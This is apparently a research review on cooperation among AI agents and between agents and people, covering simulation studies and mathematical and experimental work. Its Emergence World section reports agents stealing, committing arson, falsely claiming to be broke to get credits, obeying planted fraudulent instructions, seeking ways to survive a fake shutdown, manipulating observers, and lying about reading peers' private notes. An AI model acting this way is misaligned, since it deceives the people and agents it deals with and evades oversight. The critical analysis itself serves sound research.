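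The agents resembled people less closely at the level of individual players. On the grid, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average and agents in 29.1%. The standard deviation between individuals was 17 percentage points for people but only 7 for agents, so the simulation had far fewer very cooperative and very uncooperative players. On the irregular network, simulated players who cooperated at random at the average human rate matched the spread of human behaviour better than the agents did.

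People and agents also responded differently to their neighbours. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, and their response depended on what they had just done. The agents' responses were often steeper and less regular. On the grid, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought the simulation closer to the human data in some respects but didn't correct these responses.

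This matters when researchers use a simulation to predict the effect of a change. In an invented example, people cooperate with probability 0.2 + 0.5x, where x is the share of their neighbours who cooperate, and agents cooperate with probability 0.6 − 0.5x. Both groups settle at 40% cooperation. Now suppose a programme persuades a fifth of each group to always cooperate, while the rest keep their old rule. Cooperation among people rises to 60%, because each new cooperator encourages others. Among agents it rises only to about 49%, because the others cooperate less in response.

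A researcher who checked only the starting average would badly underestimate the programme's effect on people. The same problem applies when a tax, a gossip system or a persuasive member is tested in an agent-only world. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that a matching average may help predict overall cooperation under conditions close to the original experiment. To predict how people would respond to a new rule, researchers also need to compare the agents' individual decisions with people's.

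## Theft, violence and exclusion in towns of AI agents

The agents in the fishing and donation games could harm each other only by taking too much or giving too little. In the five towns of Emergence World, an agent could also punch a neighbour, empty its account or set fire to its home. The company Emergence AI built the towns to study how agents behave over weeks, and published a first study in May 2026 and a second in September. People designed and watched the towns, and in the second study also sent the agents false messages, but no human lived there as an equal.

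### Earning energy, breaking rules and changing them

Each town had ten agents, whose names and occupations were the same in every town. The occupations included scientist, explorer and conflict mediator. Agents lost energy constantly and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, the town's currency, and each agent started with three. Every few days, agents presented their achievements and voted on who deserved a grant of credits. An agent that ran short between grants could ask for a gift or steal. One theft took everything the victim had, up to ten credits, and could leave the victim unable to recharge.

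The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the program did not block them. Agents had more than 120 tools, including ones for punching, stealing and arson, which worked whenever the agent was close enough to its target. Agents could also change the rules by vote. A proposal could amend the constitution, redistribute credits, create an agent or permanently remove one. It passed if 70% of all agents, including its author, supported it, so in a town of ten it needed six votes besides the author's.

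Akkil and colleagues gave all five towns the same starting conditions, varied only the model, and ran them for 15 days. They counted successful punches, thefts and acts of arson as crimes.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Proposals and votes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 332 votes, 98% in favour | 32 |
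| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed models | 3 | 237 or 352 | Most votes of any town, about 55% in favour | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | Few proposals, most votes in favour | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Some proposals, no votes | 0 |

The paper gives 237 crimes for the mixed town. The figure of 352 and the totals for Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini come from a post on the company's website. In that post, Akkil and colleagues also report that the Grok town lasted about four days and the GPT-5-mini town less than seven. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but failed to do what they needed to survive.

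Violence began in the Grok town within hours. An agent named Blackbox punched another agent, Anchor, who hit back within the same minute. Just over an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and stole its credits. Five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day.

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on their first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that research claims must be testable. Akkil and colleagues describe the 98% approval rate as rubber-stamping, even though the prompt told agents not to vote for everything. The voting rule may partly explain the rate, because a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had voted for it. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 each, so voting usually stopped around the point where a proposal passed, and up to three opponents may never have voted.

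The Claude town also had the most confirmed false claims. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag possible deception among 70,489 logged actions from the five towns, then checked the flags against the credit ledger and other records. In 18 cases in the Claude town, an agent asking for credits claimed to have none when it still had some. They confirmed seven such cases in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. The Claude total covers only a few episodes, because a plea sent to five neighbours counts as five cases. All the flagged actions in the Claude town date from the tenth day or later, so a one-week test would have missed them.

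### Two Claude agents among other models

Akkil and colleagues' boldest conclusion, drawn from the mixed-model town, is that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the population around it. They call the resulting change "normative drift". This would be a composition effect, a change in an agent's behaviour caused by who else is in the population. The rates below are the share of all logged actions that they counted as violations.

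| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Violations there | Rate there | Rate in the model's own town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Flora, Mira, Anchor | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok | Blackbox, Anvil, Genome | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Horizon, Spark | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude | Kade, Lovely | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

The Claude result depends on one agent, a "risk researcher" named Kade, who took 1,826 actions in the Claude town without a violation. In the mixed town, Flora burned Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora, citing the fires, and then stole from Flora twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and Lovely had none.

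These rates alone are weak evidence of a change. If Kade had the same underlying rate in both towns, 1,826 actions would produce 1.3 violations on average, with a 26% chance of none. This calculation still overstates the evidence because it treats three acts from a single quarrel as independent. The log is more informative because it shows that Kade acted against the agent that had burned its home. Nobody committed arson in the Claude town, so retaliation explains the episode without any change in Kade's norms. Emergence AI could test this by adding a scripted arsonist to an all-Claude town and seeing whether Kade responds the same way.

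Retaliation could also explain why the Grok agents' rate was ten times lower in the mixed town. Suppose two agents each answer a punch with another punch with probability r. One punch then leads on average to a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

punches. With an invented value of 0.9 for r, that is ten punches. If the second agent never hits back, there is only one. The number of crimes falls tenfold although the first agent's policy is the same in both cases.

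Differences in occupation make Grok's violation rates in the two towns harder to compare. The rate in the Grok town is an average over all ten occupations, but Grok ran only three of them in the mixed town. The three did not include those of Anchor, whose instructions recommend "physical confrontations", or Flora, whose instructions suggest destabilising rivals. A fair comparison would follow the same three characters in both towns. Still, occupation can't fully explain the violations. Kade had a violation rate of 3.6% in the Grok town, and Anchor committed only three violations in the mixed town despite its instructions.

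The evidence that the mixed population restrained the Gemini agents is even weaker. Flora and Mira account for 216 of the town's 237 violations. The three Gemini agents' rates ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%, a much wider gap than that between the two towns' averages.

Scarcity could also spread crime, though only 24 of the 237 violations were thefts. Another 55 were arson, which brought the arsonist no credits, and the other 158 were mostly punches. One theft could lead to more, because an agent that loses all its credits has a reason to steal from somebody else, and its victim may then do the same. The mixed town was the most unequal of the three with survivors. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one agent has everything, was 0.59, compared with 0.51 in the Gemini town and 0.48 in the Claude town. The title of Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime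 and self-destruction to survive* likewise gives survival as the motive.

The prompt gave agents a different reason to attack each other. Each agent had to maintain its "influence" as well as its energy. The prompt listed punching and intimidation as ways to restore influence, along with publishing articles and winning votes. The same passage included a warning that physical violence was criminal. Agents could therefore meet one of their stated needs by breaking a rule, even when they had plenty of credits.

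In the company's post, Akkil and colleagues favour imitation as an explanation, suggesting that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but the Claude agents' behaviour offers little support for this. Kade repeatedly saw Flora commit arson but never did so itself, and both its thefts were from Flora. Lovely lived among the same neighbours but built a monument to dead agents and published a statistical study of aggression in the town. Claude agents made none of the confirmed false claims in the mixed town, whereas those in the Claude town made 18, but two agents are too few to establish that mixed company improved behaviour.

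Imitation could still have restrained the Grok agents, who had fewer violent examples to copy than in their own town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to a "low-violation majority", but elsewhere in the paper they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority". The first description is more accurate, since eight of the ten agents committed at most nine violations each.

### Removal by vote

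Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues write in the company's post that this happened when seven agents had died. The deaths left fewer offenders and potential victims, which is a simpler explanation than the one they suggest in the paper, that the agents may have developed restraint.

According to the company's post, Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal after governance and her relationships had broken down. In her diary, she called it "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". This probably happened in the mixed town, where Mira ran on Gemini. If so, the vote removed one of that town's two main offenders. A Romanian news report, *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, places the episode in the Gemini town, but that can't be right because all ten agents there survived.

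The diary entry doesn't show that Mira wanted to die. In Rehm's fishing simulation, a note about duty to the community was enough to make most agents vote for their own removal. Mira also had instructions to find fulfilment and do what was best for the city. Emergence AI would need to repeat the vote without such instructions to see how much they mattered.

### The second study

Emergence World 2 began on 29 June 2026. Reports differ on the number of towns. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts seven and gives a duration of 16 days. A Hungarian news report, Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot*, lists eight, seven of which each ran on a single model:

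- Claude Opus 4.8
- Gemini 3.5 Flash
- GPT-5.5
- Grok 4.3
- Qwen 3.7 Max
- DeepSeek v4 Pro
- Mistral Medium 3.5

The eighth town had a mixed population. There were probably eight towns, since Qubit identifies each one, and Barkley's figure would fit if it excluded the mixed town.

The researchers planned three disturbances and delivered them through channels the agents already used. On day 4 they began sending fraudulent messages that promised free credits and encouraged agents to run outside code. On day 10 they issued a false notice that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down advanced AI, including the town. On day 13 they introduced a search tool that gave agents access to each other's private diaries and notes. The tool came with a clear statement that it resulted from a security breach.

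All ten agents in the Gemini town encountered the fraud. One used the code to raise its own balance. Three days later it set fire to the bank, reasoning that this would create new money. The fraudulent material had more or less suggested this idea. Credits went to accounts chosen by the researchers posing as attackers, and internal data left the town.

Another agent in the Gemini town had correctly identified the attack within minutes, and residents had received a warning. The same agent later used the attacker's style to trick its neighbours out of money. This is better evidence of imitation than Kade's thefts, because the agent reused a method it had seen.

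Agents also kept harmful material in their memories. Three Mistral agents saved the attacker's code as useful technical documentation. In the Gemini town, an agent found the link in an old message 46 hours after the attack had ended and tried it again. According to Qubit, no town removed the traces of the attack.

The false shutdown notice showed how poorly corrections spread. Every town reacted before checking the claim. The Gemini agents passed a constitutional amendment within 78 minutes, then five more, and voted unanimously to dissolve the bank. They also discussed moving together to a parallel world, which didn't exist and which they never tried to build. Barkley reports more generally that agents explored ways to survive deletion, but the Gemini agents, at least, were planning within a shared fiction rather than trying to escape.

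After 2 hours and 45 minutes, the DeepSeek agents discovered that no shutdown law existed, but over the next five days, agents treated the shutdown as real in more than 500 queries. The agent that had published the correction made 56 of them. Storing a correction evidently doesn't stop agents from treating a false claim as true if the claim appears in more of the messages and memories that reach the prompt than the correction does.

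The same weakness can lead a group to expel an agent because of a rumour. Barkley reports that agents in one scenario accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Suppose one agent makes an accusation and five others repeat it. A seventh agent then has six messages that seem to support each other but all come from one source. If it counts them as six witnesses, the group can reach the 70% threshold used in the first study without any new evidence. The reports don't establish that the vote happened exactly this way, but a sensible test would be to require a record of the alleged act before any removal vote.

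Agents responded very differently to the diary search tool. Nine Gemini agents ran 185 searches, 140 of them by a single agent. One Qwen agent said it would not read others' notes, then searched them six times for secrets to use against their authors. In the GPT town, agents ran eleven searches, all to find out what had leaked about the tool itself. One publicly refused to look for compromising information, and another offered two credits to anyone who could prove that a vote or decision had drawn on leaked material.

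The towns' language also changed. In each town, one agent introduced a phrase that others adopted within days and then used without explanation. GPT agents used "clean null" 863 times to describe a search that had properly established there was nothing to find. In the Claude town, agents used "name-first" 1,065 times to mean putting one's name to a claim and accepting responsibility for it. They also combined "cold" with other words to describe work by someone with no stake in the result.

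Barkley reports that human observers found the agents' language hard to understand and that agents tried to conceal their activities. The phrases Qubit describes look more like workplace jargon than a secret code. They use ordinary English words, have stable meanings, and mostly concern checking facts and taking responsibility. Agents could easily pick them up from each other's messages. Evidence that agents hid their actions would have to come from what they hid, not from unfamiliar vocabulary.

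### Objections to both studies

In the first study, Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times" but report detailed results from one representative run. They write that the broad pattern was the same each time but the numbers varied. Ten agents in one town are not ten independent trials, because one agent who commits arson can affect the other nine. To compare models properly, the researchers would need to publish the number of survivors and crimes from every run.

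They acknowledge this limitation and don't claim to rank models. News coverage ranked them anyway. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, put Claude's safety and the Grok town's extinction in the headline. The first study also used cheaper models instead of each company's strongest, and its version of Grok answered without an extended reasoning stage. The second study used newer models, which partly answers the objection that the results are out of date. But it also added planned attacks, so differences between the two studies can't be attributed to the models alone.

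The tools themselves may have encouraged crime. Akkil and colleagues included them to create moral dilemmas. The description of the arson tool called it an extreme criminal act, to be used only "if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads like a stage direction. The general prompt also included instructions to favour action and look for secrets. The Claude agents had the same tools and committed no crimes, so offering the tools isn't enough to produce arson, but it may affect how much arson other models commit. Ye and colleagues found that a prompt's layout alone can change how often agents cooperate, so it is especially important to repeat the test with different wording.

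The same wording makes it hard to distinguish role-play from a stable disposition to cause harm. The company's post presents Mira's attempt to manipulate human observers through public messages as unprogrammed behaviour. But Mira's occupation was behaviour analyst, and her instructions were to run social experiments and influence others, so she was extending her assigned job to a new audience. An action taken in role-play can still be harmful, since the same tool call would have the same effect outside a game, but the role-play makes it harder to predict whether the model would act that way in a different setting. Unplanned group behaviour has also been reported outside simulations. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in a real evaluation had coordinated without being asked.

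The crime counts are also imprecise. The mixed town has 237 violations in the paper and 352 crimes in the company's post, while the automated classifier produced 600 flags, including attempts and mere mentions of crimes. The paper's table lists 28 arsons by Flora, but its account of the same run gives 56. One of Kade's three violations is a threat, although the paper's definition of a crime doesn't include threats. These differences don't affect the contrast between zero and several hundred crimes, but they matter for smaller comparisons, such as those involving Kade. The totals also count a punch the same as a fire that closes a building for four hours.

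Emergence AI's explanation for the crimes fits some of the evidence poorly. According to *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, the company's chief executive denied that the agents had consciously rebelled, arguing that safety instructions get lost as chains of decisions grow long. But the program repeated the warnings against violence and theft each turn, and the Grok agents started fighting within hours. The explanation better fits the Claude town, where false claims appeared late, although Akkil and colleagues have not shown that the length of the run caused them.

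The company also has a commercial interest in its conclusion. It recommends safeguards outside the model that make prohibited actions impossible, and Qubit notes that the company sells business services based on this approach. Qubit adds that the data are public, so others can check them. The recommendation is reasonable, particularly since agents in the second study recognised an attack and still followed its instructions. Akkil and colleagues also cite a mathematical result that a suitable adversarial prompt can bring out any behaviour to which a model assigns some probability. This supports external limits as a defence against attackers, but it doesn't show that ordinary neighbours will corrupt a well-behaved agent.

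Neither study appears to have tested the recommended safeguard by comparing a town that only prohibited arson with an otherwise identical town where the program blocked it. Such a comparison should also track votes to remove agents and false pleas for credits. Agents do both with tools they need for ordinary life in the town, so blocking the arson tool would not prevent either.

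## Mathematical models of humans and machines in one population

Several mathematical models put simulated people and machines in one population to study how AI agents would change the behaviour of people around them. Emergence World can't show this because no humans lived in its towns. In the models, people tend to copy strategies that earn more, while machines follow rules that the researchers set in advance. The results follow from these assumptions, which only experiments with real people can test.

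### How strategies spread by imitation

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies become common when successful ones spread. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in work on conflict between animals. A successful strategy spreads among animals because its users leave more offspring, while in models of human society it spreads because others copy it.

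The standard description is the replicator equation. For a population in which everyone either cooperates or defects, it is:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(u − v)

Here x is the share of people who cooperate, and dx/dt is how fast that share changes. The average payoff is u for a cooperator and v for a defector. Cooperation spreads when u is larger than v and declines when u is smaller. The factor x(1 − x) reflects how often cooperators and defectors meet and can copy each other. It is zero when everyone behaves the same way, because there is no other strategy to copy. If 60% of people cooperate and earn 0.1 more than defectors, the share of cooperators grows by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points, per unit of time.

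### Machines that always cooperate

Machines that always cooperate can make cooperation spread through a population if cooperating becomes the better choice once enough others do it. Suppose two cooperators who meet earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 0.5 and the defector gains 0.5. If a share y of the whole population cooperates, a cooperator earns 1.5y − 0.5 on average and a defector earns 0.5y. The cooperator's advantage is y − 0.5, so cooperation spreads only if more than half the population already cooperates.

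Now suppose machines that always cooperate make up a share m of the population. The total share of cooperators is then m + (1 − m)x, and it reaches one half when

x = (0.5 − m)/(1 − m)

With no machines, half the people must cooperate for cooperation to spread. If machines that always cooperate make up 20% of the population, only 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of the people must cooperate. A population in which 40% of people cooperate would drift towards defection without the machines and towards full cooperation with them. Once more than half the people cooperate, the designer could remove the machines and cooperation would continue to spread. If the machines always defected instead, 62.5% of people would have to cooperate.

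Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, studied this game but let ordinary players also copy the fixed cooperators. About four fixed cooperators for every ten ordinary players were then enough to get everyone to cooperate, even if no ordinary player cooperated at first. Without that copying, it would take as many fixed cooperators as ordinary players. When players paid less attention to differences in payoff, fewer than one fixed cooperator for every ten ordinary players was enough.

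The effect of fixed cooperators depends on the game. Under the same copying rule, Cardillo and Masuda found no tipping point in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always earns more. Fixed cooperators could even reduce cooperation among the other players in a game where each player does best by doing the opposite of their partner, because defectors had more partners to exploit.

### Machines that copy a player's choice

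In the earlier public goods game with five players and a tripled pot, a player gets back 0.6 for each unit they pay in. A machine that always pays makes everyone richer but doesn't change this return. If the machine instead copies your choice, your return rises to 1.2, because each unit you pay puts two units in the pot, which are tripled to six and split five ways. The table shows this for a group with one machine and three other people who keep their money.

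| The machine | Your result if you pay | Your result if you keep |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Copies your choice | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The comparison between paying and keeping doesn't depend on whether any of the other three people pay. The copying machine works by withholding its contribution when you keep your money. When you pay, it gives you no more than the machine that always pays.

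Hintze and Adami developed this idea into the Michigan State model in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024), later published in *npj Complexity*. They simulated 1,024 players, each with its own probability of contributing. Players met in groups of five, and those with higher scores were more likely to pass their probability on to the next generation. Random changes introduced new probabilities. Hintze and Adami replaced a chosen share of each player's neighbours with machines and ran the simulation for 10,000 generations.

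When the machines always paid, the players became no more cooperative. Players still found it worthwhile to pay only when the pot multiplied contributions by at least five. When players could set the machines' behaviour, they made the machines pay and kept their own money. Michigan State University's press release *Can AI make society less selfish?* states that this made the situation worse, but in the 2024 preprint the required multiplier stayed the same and total cooperation rose because the machines were paying.

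Only machines that copied the player lowered the requirement. If a player has k neighbours and a share ρ of them are copying machines, a decision to pay brings 1 + ρk units into the pot on average. With a multiplier of r, the player gets back r(1 + ρk)/(k + 1). Paying is worthwhile when this is at least 1, or

r ≥ (k + 1)/(1 + ρk)

If one of a player's four neighbours is a copying machine, the required multiplier falls from 5 to 2.5. If all four are, it falls to 1 and there is no longer a dilemma. Below the required multiplier, players learn to keep their money, and the machines copy that too.

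This result depends on machines copying perfectly, as Hintze and Adami acknowledge. If the one machine in the table copies you with probability q and otherwise does the opposite, your return per unit is 1.2q, so paying is worthwhile only if it copies you more than five times in six.

A less obvious assumption is that each game has one central player whom all the machines copy. Only that player's score counts, and players take turns in the central position. In an ordinary game with four people and one machine, the machine can't copy everybody. If it copies one person at random, each unit you pay brings in another quarter of a unit from the machine on average. With a tripled pot, your return is then 0.75 per unit, so keeping the money is better again. Two machines among the five players would let you break even, and three would make paying worthwhile. The published formula therefore gives a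 much stronger effect than a few machines would have in a shared group.

### When unconditional help works

Machines that always paid failed in the Michigan State model partly because players never copied them. Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, allowed people to copy machines in the donation game, where helping costs c and gives the recipient b. Each person compares payoffs with another member of the population and copies that member with probability

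1/(1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much more the other member earns and β is how strongly payoffs influence the choice. At β = 0, people copy half the time regardless of payoffs. At a high β, they almost never copy someone who earns less.

In a large population, machines that always help then have two effects. They help defectors as much as cooperators, so the payoff advantage of defecting stays at c. But they also never stop cooperating, so people always have a cooperator to copy. The share of people who cooperate settles at

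m/[(1 − m)(e^(βc) − 1)]

where m is again the machines' share of the population. If the formula gives more than 1, everyone cooperates. With a cost of 1 and machines making up 10% of the population, all people end up cooperating at β = 0.1, about 6% at β = 1 and almost nobody at β = 5.

The general formula given by Booker and colleagues implies that everyone cooperates if machines make up at least 1 − e^(−βc) of the population. Their simplified version contains an algebra error. The correct thresholds are about 10% at β = 0.1 and 63% at β = 1.

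If machines help only cooperators, people in the same large population earn more by cooperating than by defecting when mb > c, where m is the machines' share of the population, b is the benefit of being helped and c is the cost of helping. If the benefit is twice the cost, such machines must make up more than half the population. Booker and colleagues conclude that unconditional helpers work better where payoffs have little influence on people's behavior, and selective ones where payoffs matter more. The case for unconditional help is fragile, though, because people who barely respond to payoffs would also copy machines that always defect.

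### Machines that act on reputation

Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, studied machines that help people with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one. Their population has 100 members, who play donation games with changing partners. Each simulated person either always helps, never helps, or, like the machines, helps only those with a good reputation. Simulated people copy more successful members, including machines. After each game, an observer judges the donor, and everyone learns the verdict. Mistakes occur 1% of the time.

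The effect depends on the norm by which observers judge. Pires and Santos compared four established norms.

| Norm | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

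When the benefit of helping is twice the cost, the simulated people mostly defect without machines. Adding just four discriminating machines raises cooperation considerably under image scoring, simple standing and stern judging. Discriminators refuse to help anyone with a bad reputation, so they lose little to defectors, but they seldom meet each other when they are rare. The machines give human discriminators more partners who return help, and give other people more discriminators to copy. When Pires and Santos stopped people from copying machines, the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern.

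When the benefit is only 1.1 times the cost, machines must make up about 15% of the population to bring about the change under simple standing and stern judging, compared with about 5% at the larger benefit. The paper gives these figures as 0.15% and 0.05%, but those would be less than one machine in a population of 100.

Shunning limits the effect because anyone who meets a person with a bad reputation also gets one, whether they help or refuse. Discriminating machines produce high cooperation under this norm only if everyone always regards them as good. If everyone always regards the machines as bad, a few can still raise cooperation under the other three norms, but adding more eventually lowers it because the machines refuse to help each other and reputations across the population worsen.

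Machines that always help leave cooperation among people almost unchanged, because defectors exploit them. Even a small share of machines that never help destroys existing cooperation under every norm, even when the benefit of cooperation is high. A designer who wants to improve cooperation with a few machines therefore also has to consider how easily someone else could use a few to destroy it.

### How many bots to deploy

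In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (*PNAS*, 2026), Fu, Chen and Christakis looked for the best number of bots in a social network. Each member has k neighbours. They place bots at random, and simulated people play donation games with their neighbours. In the main model, people copy only other people, and payoffs have a very weak influence on whom they copy.

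There are two types of bots. Neutral bots give their neighbours nothing. Reciprocating bots give cooperators b − c, the net benefit of mutual cooperation, and give defectors nothing. If Δ is how much more a bot gives a cooperator than a defector, cooperation becomes the more common behaviour in the long run when the share of bots exceeds

(kc − b)/[(k − 1)(c + Δ)]

If the result is zero or less, people mostly cooperate without any bots. In the main example, each member has four neighbours and the benefit is 3.5 times the cost. The required share is then 17% for neutral bots and 5% for reciprocating ones.

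The required share differs from the best share. For a network of 800 members, Fu and colleagues' formula gives the following long-run rates of cooperation among people.

| Bots' share of the network | With neutral bots | With reciprocating bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 42% |
| 20% | 51% | 69% |
| 45% | 56% | 78% |
| 80% | 53% | 61% |

In this example, the best share of bots is between 40% and 50%, slightly lower for reciprocating bots than for neutral ones. A 20% share of reciprocating bots achieves about three quarters of the possible gain. The 20% figure may be more useful, since an operator would have to fill nearly half a community with bots to get the full gain.

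Neutral bots help cooperation even though they give people nothing. They reduce contact between cooperators and defectors and leave each person with fewer human neighbours, which makes it easier for cooperators to benefit one another. But if there are too many bots, cooperators can't form groups and their behaviour can't spread. A person with only one human neighbour can copy only that neighbour, however little the neighbour earns.

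Cooperation therefore falls back towards 50%, the level that random choices would produce. The decline doesn't show that bots make people selfish. Fu and colleagues warn that their formula becomes less accurate when bots outnumber people.

The model has no best strength of influence, because a larger Δ always lowers the required share and raises cooperation. The practical limit would be the cost of the bots' rewards, which Fu and colleagues leave open. If bots instead favoured defectors by more than c, no number of them would make cooperation more common than defection. The researchers found a similar threshold and best share with bots running on language models, but they still simulated the people. They also acknowledge that payoffs may matter much more in real life than their formula assumes.

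### People who object, machines that learn and owners with their own aims

Real people may notice which players are machines and treat them differently. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports that people cooperated as much with agents given a fair persona as with human partners, but less with agents given a selfish or cooperative one. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut concluded in *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) that a bot's behaviour matters more than its identity. Han and colleagues add that attitudes towards machines differ between societies, which a single copying rule can't represent.

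Booker and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving people a separate β for copying machines. But a lower β makes copying more random and less dependent on payoffs. Machines that always help earn less than defectors, so lowering β makes people copy them more often. A separate β therefore can't represent someone who refuses to imitate a machine. If people were half as willing to copy a machine as to copy another person, the formula for always-helping machines would give half as many human cooperators, unless there were enough machines to make everyone cooperate anyway.

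Most of the models also assume that machines never change their behavior. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) still uses machines that always make fair offers. The assumption matters because a machine's fixed behavior is often what makes it useful. In the coordination game, a machine that learned from its own payoffs would start defecting whenever fewer than half the population cooperated. It would then act like any other player, and the tipping point would return to 50%.

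Hintze and Adami suggest that a machine could also learn to reciprocate. *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (Neto, Pires and colleagues, 2025) combines experiments with children and mathematical modelling to study whether artificial agents can learn to cooperate given the children's strategies, and how the learning algorithm affects the result.

Someone also has to fund the machines' contributions. In the public goods game, a machine gets back only 0.6 units for each unit it contributes, so an owner who wants a profit would rather set it to keep the money. The Michigan State simulation includes one version of this problem, in which players make the machines contribute but do not contribute themselves. However, those players bear none of the machines' costs, as real owners usually would.

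Han and colleagues point out that models usually treat machines as independent, whereas one company may control many of them. Shared ownership could help or harm cooperation. An owner with two machines in the same five-player game gets back 1.2 for each unit that either machine contributes, and so has a selfish reason to contribute. But Hintze and Adami give the example of a car maker that programs its self-driving cars to give way mainly to cars of its own brand. Such cars would cooperate less with people who bought another brand.

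## Experiments with humans and AI agents in the same group

Real people can do things that the simulated people in these models can't, such as guess that a partner is a machine and decide not to follow it. In the first well-known experiment, Shirado and Christakis (2017) added very simple bots to networks of people playing a coordination game. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* recounts that bots that added some randomness helped the whole group coordinate better by freeing it when it was stuck. Suppose four players in a line, A to D, must each choose red or green so that no neighbours match, and they have chosen red, green, green and red. B clashes with C, but switching to red would make B clash with A instead. C has the same problem with D. If A is a bot that randomly switches to green, B clashes with both neighbours and switches to red. The line is then green, red,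 green, red, with no clashes.

Later studies turned to cooperation between one person and one machine. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, report that Crandall and colleagues (2018) roughly doubled mutual cooperation by letting the machine send prewritten messages, which raised cooperation to about the level of two people playing together. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) found that telling people their partner was an algorithm made the interaction less efficient. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), much of what researchers know about human-AI cooperation still comes from one person interacting with one machine.

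Four experiments from 2026 put language-model agents into larger groups. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and agents try to agree on a description of a shape. The other three are the road-choice, opinion and word-guessing experiments. The table covers only their mixed groups.

| Task | Participants | AI share | What people knew about AI |
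|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a shape | 55 people and 41 agents in four groups of 24 | 12.5%, 33.3%, 50% or 75% | Agents might be present |
| Choosing a road | 240 people and 240 agents in 24 rooms of 20 | 25%, 50% or 75% | Some drivers were agents, but not how many or which |
| Passing on opinions | 100 people and 100 agent turns in one network | 50% | Not whether a person or an AI wrote a statement |
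| Guessing a word | 114 people and an agent, taking turns in 200 games | About 50% | Not that AI might be involved |

### Groups that need to agree

In the shape experiment, all 24 participants saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of simple geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the program paired them at random, and each wrote one sentence describing the figure. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were in meaning. This score also determined the human participants' pay. Chen and colleagues measured consensus as the average similarity between all pairs of sentences in the last round.

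| Agents in the group of 24 | Final consensus | Share of pairs with one person and one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.751 | 23% |
| 8 | 0.534 | 46% |
| 12 | 0.594 | 52% |
| 18 | 0.725 | 39% |

Consensus did not rise or fall steadily with the number of agents, which Chen and colleagues explain by who adapted to whom. With three agents, the agents seemed to adapt to the people's wording, though three are too few to be sure. With eight or more, people adapted to the agents more than the agents adapted to them. With numbers in between, neither side adapted enough to produce a common description.

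The consensus measure could explain some of this pattern. A group that splits into two camps gets a low score even if each camp agrees internally. Suppose two people's sentences always have a similarity of 0.70, two agents' 0.80, and a person's and an agent's 0.45. The group average then falls from 0.70 without agents to 0.59 with eight or twelve, and recovers to 0.66 with 18, although nobody has changed their behaviour. These invented figures don't reproduce the gain with three agents, but they show that the score can dip in the middle without agents preventing people from agreeing with each other. Comparing people's sentences only with other people's would show whether they did. With 18 agents, only 15 of the 276 pairs consist of two people, so the high score mostly reflects agreement among agents.

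The content of the agreement changed more clearly. Typical words in the final descriptions included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three agents, and "triangle" and "square" in the group with 18. The average score for using comparisons with real things, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.05. People in the group with 18 agents also agreed less with the final description than those in the group with three, even though they had helped produce it.

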